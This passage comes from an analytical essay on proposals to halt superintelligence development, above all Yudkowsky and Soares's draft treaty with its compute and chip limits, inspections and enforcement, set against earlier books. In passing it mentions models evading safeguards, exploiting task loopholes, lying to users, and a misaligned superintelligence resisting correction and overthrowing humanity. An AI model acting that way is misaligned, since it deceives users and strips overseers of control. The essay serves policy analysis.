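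Ord's figures give little reason to hurry. As the universe expands, some galaxies move permanently out of reach, but each year humanity loses only about one part in five billion of what it could ever use. Waiting a century would mean losing about one part in 50 million.

The other dangers are a better reason not to wait. If they carry a risk of about 8% per century, spread evenly, and an aligned superintelligence would remove them, then a ten-year delay adds about 0.8 percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that, a modest requirement when that risk starts at 10%. Ord does not make this calculation in his recommendations, and it holds only if governments could enforce the delay.

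### What governments have built since

Ord developed the institutional side of his plan after the book. *Future proof* (Ord and Mercer 2021) makes recommendations to the British government on AI, biosecurity and the management of extreme risks. *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord 2022), an essay for the United Nations, describes an international body with expert forecasters, the trust of many countries and a strong ability to coordinate them. Ord compares creating it to writing a constitution for humanity, and admits that countries were not yet willing to give up the necessary sovereignty. A crisis might change their minds, as the Second World War did before the United Nations was founded. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, which reprints part of the essay, objects that trust has to grow from local communities and that national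 elites may be unable to supply it.

Governments have so far created institutions that mostly study risks or give advice. In 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models, but did not make it a regulator. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI. The panel, whose 40 members the Assembly appointed in early 2026, can assess evidence but cannot restrict developers. A 2022 US law required the government to assess catastrophic and existential risks, which is part of the job Ord had in mind for a senior official.

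Future generations have gained recognition but little power. Wales already had a commissioner for them when Ord wrote. He noted that the commissioner had no binding authority and, he believed, spent no time on risks to humanity as a whole. He was unsure whether such a post was a first step or a token that would let governments claim they had dealt with the problem. A bill to extend the Welsh approach to the whole United Kingdom did not become law. The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but it is not binding.

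No treaty has made it a crime to recklessly impose a risk of human extinction. On nuclear weapons, Ord asked the United States and Russia to renew New START, the treaty limiting their long-range weapons, and to revive a lapsed treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He also wanted the United States to take its land-based long-range missiles off hair-trigger alert, and he wanted international inspectors to have more capacity to verify compliance with agreements. The two countries extended New START in 2021, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

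## What do Yudkowsky and Soares want banned, and could a ban work?

Ord wanted stronger institutions but did not say what they should forbid AI developers to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence everywhere, along with the research and large training runs that lead toward it, and to obey the ban themselves. They base this proposal on a claim about how developers make AI.

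### Why they think no builder would be safe

When the online magazine Persuasion asked Soares why the book calls AI grown and not built, he said that programmers can look for and rewrite the faulty lines when ordinary software goes wrong, but that AI is different. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a report from a team at MIRI, explains why. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which can run into the trillions. Researchers can sometimes link particular patterns in the weights to particular inputs or outputs. But nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training.

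The argument for a ban has four steps:

1. Developers grow an AI through training and do not design its goals.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals they want.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat any attempt to correct it, so its developers would get no second try.
4. Nobody can therefore build one safely with present methods, however careful or well-meaning they are.

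For the second step, Scher and colleagues point to failures on easier problems. Users can get around a model's safeguards with carefully worded requests. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although developers try to prevent both. For the third step, Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Tegmark similarly warned that the first serious mistake might also be the last.

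The conclusion applies to a cautious company, a democratic government and the kind of joint international project that Bostrom favoured. Scher and colleagues write that regulators and standards bodies do not know how to align advanced AI either, so their licence would not make a project safe.

A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, finds the book's central thesis unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for the third step. If capabilities rise gradually, researchers may learn a lot from weaker systems, and those systems may do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and a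 more capable one may be too dangerous to trust. This is a good reason not to rely on using weaker systems for alignment research, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

Scher and colleagues also argue that a ban would be justified even without the book's near-certainty of doom. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Ord estimated about the same risk from AI but did not call for a halt. Someone who accepts that estimate still has to decide whether a ban would work and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

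### What the book asks for

Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections at length on the book's website. *Resources for Chapter 13*, a page on the site, calls a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward. Their proposal has five main parts.

- **A treaty.** Countries would agree not to build superintelligence and not to let anyone else build it.
- **Monitored chips.** Inspectors would watch every large group of the specialised chips that developers use to train AI.
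- **A research ban.** Governments would make it illegal to look for more efficient ways of building AI.
- **Enforcement.** If a country insisted on going ahead, the others would stop it, with military strikes as a last resort.
- **Smarter people.** During the wait, scientists would look for ways to raise human intelligence, so that people might become able to solve the alignment problem.

The book suggests that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that cost around $30,000 each in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that nine are dangerous, but they argue in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects, whereas one set too high would kill everyone. They therefore think humanity should not try to find out exactly how large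 a data centre can safely be.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the Q&A on their book's website that the monitoring behind a ban cannot last forever and that the world will need another way out. They prefer human enhancement, but it is the least developed part of their plan, and their draft treaty contains no provision for it. If enhancement worked only on embryos, for example, the first enhanced researchers would not start work for more than twenty years. Smarter people might also fail to solve the problem, or might use their abilities to build AI.

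### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online to show what an agreement might contain. They say they are not experts in international law and that the draft's numbers are guesses.

The draft treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the treaty restricts the steps that might lead to a superintelligence. It treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to build one.

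The draft treaty sets its limits in compute, counted in FLOP, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, and for all additional training of models that existed before the treaty. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let inspectors see the code and data. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

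Some existing models already exceed these limits. Scher and colleagues, who use the same limits, count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Under the ban, people could go on using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. That threshold is twice the book's limit, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably still be safe for some time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

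The chip limit supports the training limits by making a forbidden run very slow. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% use the same run would take five years.

| Compute | What the draft treaty requires | 16 chips at full speed | 16 chips at 40% use |
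|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting begins | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger training runs | 2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years, but they assume that the chips work with less precise numbers, which doubles their speed, and that they are busy half the time. Two years is therefore a realistic figure for a skilled team. The chip limit gives much less protection against post-training, since 16 unmonitored chips could pass the post-training threshold in a few months. The treaty would depend more on the law and on informants for those runs.

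Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger groups of chips and bring them under monitoring. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each one from production to installation. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

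A new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, would run the system. Its 15-member executive council would consist of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions would need a simple majority. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

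The agency would also divide sensitive AI research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. It could interview researchers and track where they worked and lived. People who reported violations would have a right to asylum.

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence.

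### The version built around the United States and China

Scher and colleagues published a revised agreement in November 2025 that keeps the limits on training and chips but changes who is in charge. The United States and China would be the council's first members, because the authors think no agreement could work without both.

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares's online draft | Scher and colleagues |
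|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | 15 states | The United States and China at first |
| How does it decide? | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Who approves training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP? | The agency; no answer within 30 days usually counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site, in writing |
| Which methods may those runs use? | Any that are not banned | Only those on an approved list |
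| What may the agency monitor about researchers? | Their jobs and whereabouts | Their jobs |
| Who can amend the text? | All member states together | The council |

A two-country council could act quickly and would suit the governments with the most to lose. Its serious weakness is that inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory. Neither could do so alone under the 15-member council. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's own intelligence services to compensate. American intelligence might well discover a hidden Chinese project, or Chinese intelligence an American one, but the country that made the discovery would then have to act outside the inspection system.

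The revised agreement is also clearer about what it would permit. It encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, provided the work does not advance general abilities. It also suggests conditions for lifting the ban, including an alignment research field with several years of success, agreement among experts on which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single monitored project that proceeds cautiously. These are only possibilities for world leaders to consider, so the proposal is still a halt, though it is closer to a pause than the online draft is.

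In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical series of stages leading to the full agreement, though they don't recommend it as a plan. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance, and in the fourth they would bring the full agreement into force. Research on alignment and other problems would follow, and superintelligence would come last. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with small steps because they think the situation is already out of control.

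Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also say it is hard to predict how well the agreement would stop a hidden project or a country that hadn't joined.

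### Would governments sign?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that no government that understood the danger would reject a ban. Leaders who expected a superintelligence to kill them and their children would have no reason to build one. They cite North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has never used them in war, because its leaders do not want to die.

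The argument depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some leaders might take the gamble if they saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A leader who put the risk at about 20%, as Ord's figures imply, would have a strong reason to want a treaty but might still cheat if a rival seemed likely to build the system first, so the treaty would have to rely more on the threat of force.

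People also disagree about how to persuade leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of the book, MIRI believes the public is tired of carefully tested messages and may respond to a blunt one. People who favour smaller steps think moderation keeps them on good terms with industry and government. Each group would keep its own style even if it were less effective, because it expresses what they believe.

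Another objection is that a deal would help China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. This is a good argument against a pause by the United States alone or a treaty that nobody can check, but a weaker one against a treaty that stops both countries and puts inspectors in both, because China could not then use the time to overtake.

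The institute also says that arms control relies on counting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. But the draft treaty restricts computing power, factories and research, which closely match the inputs the institute lists, and does not try to count AI systems. The institute is right that restricting these inputs sacrifices more than limiting missiles does, because the same chips also run useful commercial services.

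### Could a country hide a project?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's AI projects could be detected because they are large and depend on few suppliers. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they explain that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips running for months. A data centre of that size uses as much electricity as a small city. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML supplies. They think even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

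This argument is strong for the largest sites but much weaker for small ones. Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip rule to be difficult to enforce, and say they avoided a lower limit partly because it would be even harder to enforce. Millions of chips are already in use, so monitoring new ones would not be enough. China is also developing its own suppliers, over which TSMC and ASML have no influence.

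A treaty can be useful even if inspectors don't find every chip. If they missed a few small groups, each would still need years to carry out a forbidden training run. The greater danger is that a government helps hide a large project on its own territory. Scher and colleagues would combine inspections with intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers, but they do not claim that these would always succeed.

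A country could also break the treaty openly. Because the treaty lets people keep their chips for permitted uses, a government that seized the chips in its territory could quickly start a large training run. If the world's AI chips were destroyed instead, that government would need perhaps ten years to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying the chips because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

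### Could better algorithms defeat the chip limits?

Limits on compute become less effective as researchers find ways to build equally capable AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two chips after two years to give the same protection. After three years it would be less than one chip, and ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI. A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two average years of progress.

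This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research as well as large training runs. They think fear of punishment would deter almost all scientists, and that the rest would work more slowly without money or colleagues. The number of people involved may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group working on a new approach might need only widely available computers.

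Research is therefore the hardest part of the treaty to check, because inspectors can count chips but can't observe ideas. The ban would probably slow progress a great deal by ending publication, funding and large experiments. Even a reduction from threefold to 1.2-fold a year would make the 16-chip limit last about six times as long. But the ban would not stop progress, which is another reason the halt could not last forever.

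The ban could also slow alignment research. Researchers could study existing models, and the online draft invites governments to pay for such work, but researchers could not train larger models to test whether a method still works as AI becomes more capable. Some alignment methods also make AI more useful, and the agency would have to decide whether to ban them.

The draft's focus on training is another problem, and it has become more serious since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it. It had that focus because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to do much toward building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if models learned to do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more intrusive. An Indian Express editorial, *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* (2026), observes that models now help design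 their successors. Under a treaty signed today, inspectors would have to monitor what data centres do with existing models, and it is unclear how well they could do that.

### How much power would governments gain?

Critics fear that a state able to track chips and researchers would use that power for other purposes. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their proposal would also bar governments from building a superintelligence. They add that a ban would be less intrusive now than in ten years, when people might be able to develop AI on a laptop.

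Scher and colleagues compare the ban with what they expect without it. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they think one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently.

Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) defends a milder proposal, Plan A, under which the United States and China would slow AI development together. Alexander compares its chip rules to the American rules for addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, but most people would notice nothing. He guesses that chips would cost a few percent more. He notes that the American government introduced rules in January 2026 requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are, and that hardly anyone complained.

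His comparison works well for the draft treaty's chip rules, which mostly affect large companies, but not for its research ban. Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models so that no company or country gets too far ahead, while the draft treaty would make publishing it a crime. Few medicines are covered by a law against teaching how they work, or by an agency that monitors where former researchers live. Nuclear weapons research has precedents for such restrictions, but far more people work on AI, and the boundary between AI and the rest of computer science is less clear.

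### Could enforcement start a war?

The draft treaty lets any member take "protective actions" against a country or group that it credibly suspects of trying to build a superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions. A member that attacks must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

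Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could lead to war, and think that saving humanity would justify one. They aim to make war unlikely by being clear in advance. A leader who did not believe in the danger would still hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia and other powers if all of them called it a threat to their survival. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

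But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the countries most able to build a superintelligence have them. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. North Korea is a less encouraging precedent because, as Scher and colleagues note, it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

The draft also lets a country attack first and has the council review the attack afterwards. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but that promise doesn't bind countries outside the treaty. False alarms are a particular danger because computers doing permitted work may look much like computers doing forbidden work. Requiring the council to approve strikes in advance would reduce this risk but give a violator more time. Nobody knows how quickly a hidden project could succeed, so it is unclear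 whether advance approval would be worth the delay.

This danger is a good reason to invest in inspections that all sides trust. It does not by itself justify rejecting a ban, because an unrestricted race could also lead to war, as Bostrom warned.

### What would people lose?

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the book as an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress based on thought experiments and unexamined premises, and says that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence.

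The draft treaty would still let people use existing chatbots, train small models and, with the agency's permission, develop larger ones for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But people would lose whatever more capable general-purpose systems might have achieved. If such a system would have found a cure for a common cancer ten years sooner, millions of people who might have lived would die.

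Yudkowsky and Soares take deaths caused by delay seriously in other cases. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that humanity regulates technology far too much, and that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones. They make an exception for superintelligence because a bad medicine cannot kill everyone. That exception depends on their estimate of the danger. If the estimate were much lower, the people who would die waiting would count for more. Bostrom has since developed this argument on the person-affecting view.

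### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government appears to have adopted a halt as its policy, but some legislators have proposed one. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced one on 8 September 2026 with support from several parties. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would forbid superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims. Miotti sees growing momentum, but a bill from a few legislators does not commit their government to anything.

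The heads of several AI companies have asked for something weaker than a ban. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry in September to slow the development of new capabilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to control the pace. Miotti objects that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. That goes too far even by the standards of people who want a halt, since Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

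On 21 September, 20 countries and the European Union endorsed a statement at the United Nations, released by the office of Finland's president. In it, they ask developers to test their systems before release and admit independent evaluators, and they ask governments to set common safety standards and explore a new international institution, but they do not ask anyone to stop. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

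The American government has chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Auditors may find dangerous practices that a company has missed, but these commitments do not limit how capable the company's systems may be.

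The plan to reach a halt in stages would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI by the American and Chinese leaders, but neither country signed the milder statement at the United Nations.

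## What changed between the books, and is it a trend?

The table answers the five comparison questions for each book, counting only what its authors recommend for AI.

| Book | Who must act? | What does the remedy restrict? | How binding is it? | When does it start? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Researchers, developers and donors; governments later | Nothing outright; it steers money and effort toward safety | Voluntary norms that could later become law | At once | No end stated |
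| Tegmark (2017) | AI researchers and donors | Nothing; it adds safety research | Principles without penalties | At once | When researchers have solved the safety problems |
| Russell (2019) | AI researchers, then regulators | Machines that pursue a fixed goal | Professional codes, then laws requiring approved designs | Research at once; rules when researchers can define "safe" | Never |
| Ord (2020) | Governments and international bodies, with researchers | Nothing specific | Left open | At once | Never, because protection has to last |
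| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Governments | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and AI research | A treaty with inspections and, as a last resort, force | At once | No date; they expect decades |

The main actor changes from researchers to governments. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell all relied on researchers to start the work, and Ord gave governments a larger part. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do nearly everything and mostly want AI researchers to stop.

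The measures also change from voluntary to enforced. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar and agreed to give up certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Tegmark's institute held a meeting there in 2017 but did not ask anyone to give up an experiment. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI scientists could in theory agree to a voluntary ban, as the biologists did. But given the money involved and how the companies have behaved, they think legal restrictions are almost certainly necessary. In *Why a research ban?*, they guess that a law against publishing better algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

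They mention one gentler option, paying AI researchers to work on something else, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Paying the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies a million dollars each would cost $5 billion a year, which is small compared with what investors spend on AI. But the companies could hire replacements, so this would probably work only alongside a ban.

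The remedies have changed most in what they restrict. Russell would eventually rule out one kind of machine and leave the rest of AI research unrestricted. In a 2014 passage that Nielsen quotes, Russell wrote that nobody in the field was calling for the regulation of basic research, which seemed to him "both infeasible and misdirected". Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw, among other things, basic research on more efficient AI.

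The remedies did not become stricter gradually. Russell would restrict more than Ord, who wrote a year later, and no book before 2025 proposes a limit on how capable AI may become. Without the 2025 book, the table would show some movement toward relying on governments but none toward stopping AI development. The timing of the remedies shows no trend. Every author wanted to start at once, and only Russell's and Ord's remedies, in the middle of the sequence, were meant to be permanent, while the most drastic one, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant to end eventually.

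### What stayed the same

All five books treat alignment as unsolved, but none treats it as impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that the problem does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but they think people are nowhere near a solution and cannot reliably tell a real one from one that only seems right. They compare the situation to that of alchemists, who often felt sure they were close to turning lead into gold.

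Yudkowsky and Soares also fully support humanity building smarter-than-human AI one day, as they say in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* describes the future they hope for, in which humanity's descendants explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. Bostrom and Ord could have written the same passage. Yudkowsky and Soares reject as false the choice between accepting the risks of AI now and remaining on one planet until civilisation fades away.

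Even the joint project that Bostrom favoured might have required a halt to AI development elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an international laboratory could take its time only if everyone else was banned from competing with it. Bostrom did not propose such a ban, but his sealed laboratory would have needed something like it if rivals were close.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject relying on a laboratory partly because they expect its managers to give way under pressure. Operators at Chernobyl had attempted the same safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the 1986 attempt destroyed the reactor. NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger's last flight three times before launching it. Yudkowsky and Soares infer, not entirely seriously, that people can tolerate at most three delays. Two famous disasters are poor evidence for this, since nobody remembers the launches that managers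 postponed five times and then completed safely. Bostrom had much the same worry but hoped for teams with a better culture, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to depend on.

### Is a halt differential development taken to its limit?

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, lists slowing the development of superintelligence as one of the policies to which Bostrom's principle of differential technological development applies. A halt looks like an extreme case of the same idea.

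The 2025 plan for a halt also relies on two protective measures, making people smarter and monitoring closely. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already named intelligence augmentation and surveillance as technologies that could reduce a broad range of risks, partly because they would make regulation easier to enforce.

The two approaches differ on whether safety can progress alongside capability. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is ten years away. If alignment needs twenty years of work that does not itself make AI more capable, then halving the pace of capability research gives researchers just enough time. If alignment needs a hundred years, the pace has to fall to a tenth, which would probably require a near halt. In both cases, a halt differs from milder forms of differential development only in degree.

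Now suppose that safety and capability come from the same research, and that each year of it completes 1% of the work needed for alignment and 10% of the work needed to build dangerous AI. Dangerous AI then arrives when alignment is 10% complete, however slowly the research goes, because slowing it delays both equally. More time helps only if people can use it to make progress on alignment in some other way.

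Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to this. They expect that people who study existing language models would learn how to build much more efficient AI long before they learned how to align it. So they look to biology for help, and say human enhancement cannot run alongside AI development. Enhanced researchers might solve alignment given years or decades, but not if the AI race ended six years from now.

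*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, is more optimistic. In this view, developers would hold back at each stage until they had made sure that the next systems they built would not destroy humanity. AI systems that do alignment research would shorten the wait, so some gains in capability would help safety catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody has a set of known right answers for training an AI to do this work, or a way to check whether its alignment plan would succeed.

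ChatGPT is some evidence for the optimists' view, because training it on human ratings made it both more useful and safer. But people could read and judge its answers. Whether the same would happen with an alignment plan depends on how well people can check the plan, which is much harder to test in advance.

A halt therefore has the form of differential development taken to its limit, but there is also a disagreement about which work is protective. In his programme, Tegmark counted nearly all safety research as protective, while on Yudkowsky and Soares's view some of it belongs with the dangerous technologies.

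### Do other popular books point the same way?

Five books are a very small sample, and their authors knew one another's work. Any apparent trend also depends heavily on where the list ends. A list ending in 2020 would include no call for a halt, and the last book on a list ending in November 2026 could be about winning the AI race.

The idea of refraining from building superintelligence predates 2025. In *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft of his book *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Bess (2018) argues that humanity should not build such machines unless someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. He doubts that anyone will ever guarantee this in advance. The draft includes a fictional episode, set in 2109, in which countries act together to stop a rogue government from building an illegal superintelligence. But Bess thinks history gives little reason to count on restraint,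 so he adds a "Plan B" for living with superintelligent machines.

Two widely read books from the following years propose more modest remedies. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) follows researchers trying to make machine learning fair, understandable and responsive to what people want, and places its hope mainly in their work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) for the "containment" of AI and synthetic biology. This would combine safety research, audits, licences and treaties with control over the chip supply to gain time. He rejects a general stop to new technology because he thinks stagnation would also be disastrous.

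Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He finds no proof that people can control advanced AI and thinks nobody should develop it without such proof. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on a 2022 paper of his to claim that the control problem is now known to have no solution. This claim is much stronger than saying that no one has proved a solution exists, and stronger than any claim in the five books. If it were true, waiting for a solution would be pointless and a halt would have to be permanent.

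Six months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed hard limits on the compute used to train and run AI. He would also make developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they were not careless. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection, which should encourage them to build controllable tools for medicine, science and education. He allows that humanity may choose to go further once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. His proposal combines a ban with a programme of differential development. But Aguirre calls the work an essay, and he founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, so it is hardly independent evidence of a trend.

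The books of 2026 propose other remedies. Scialabba (2026), in *AI*, reviews Robert Wright's *The God Test*, which opposes developing AI as fast as possible on all fronts with no consultation within the industry and no national or international regulation. Wright expects something very big within 10 to 20 years and wants countries to cooperate, which is closer to Bostrom's position than to a halt.

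Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on technology policy at the White House, want democracies to stay ahead in AI. Their publisher, Penguin Random House, describes *The Bitter Struggle* as an urgent case for democratic "preeminence" and adds that how democracies win may matter most of all. In closing lines quoted by Bayesian Investor, Buchanan and Collins warn that if democracies fail, it will be because they "lacked the nerve".

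With these seven, the list has twelve titles. Four of them, by Bess, Yampolskiy, Aguirre, and Yudkowsky and Soares, oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. The list is weak evidence of a trend toward this position, because the result depends so much on the date given to Bess's book. If its draft counts as a work of 2018, one of the six earlier titles takes this position and three of the six later ones do. In a random ordering of the twelve, the first six would include at most one of the four about 27% of the time. If the book is dated to its publication in 2022, none of the first five titles takes this position and four of the last seven do, which would happen by chance only about 7% of the time. The titles were also not selected at random.

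The remedies in this sample seem to have become more varied rather than shifted generally toward stopping AI development. Proposals to stop have become more common and much more detailed since 2023, but a prominent recent book urges one group of countries to win the AI race, which none of the earlier books did.

People who already feared AI may have shifted more clearly. Grace's 2022 AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, parodies colleagues who spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence because they thought coordinating enough people to stop a dangerous one was unrealistic. She calls this an error and reports that others had recently come to agree, but she takes no firm position on whether anyone should try to slow AI research.

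Even among AI safety advocates, many do not want the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of their book, most advocates still agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but the more mainstream safety organisations think Yudkowsky and Soares reject valuable work in favour of policies that governments could not carry out, and that would wreck the global economy if they did.

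## Which beliefs make a halt the better choice?

Two people can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still disagree about whether to stop. The choice depends on four inputs:

- the chance of catastrophe if someone launched a superintelligence now
- how fast that chance falls while the world waits
- what each year of waiting costs
- whose lives count.

A long but temporary halt makes most sense when the danger is high but falls slowly, and people lose little by waiting. A high chance of catastrophe alone doesn't justify one. If safety improves quickly, a short pause is enough. If it never improves, the choice is between accepting the danger and giving up superintelligence for good.

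In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assigns numbers to these inputs. He counts only the interests of people already alive, and finds that they should often accept a large risk and wait only briefly.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

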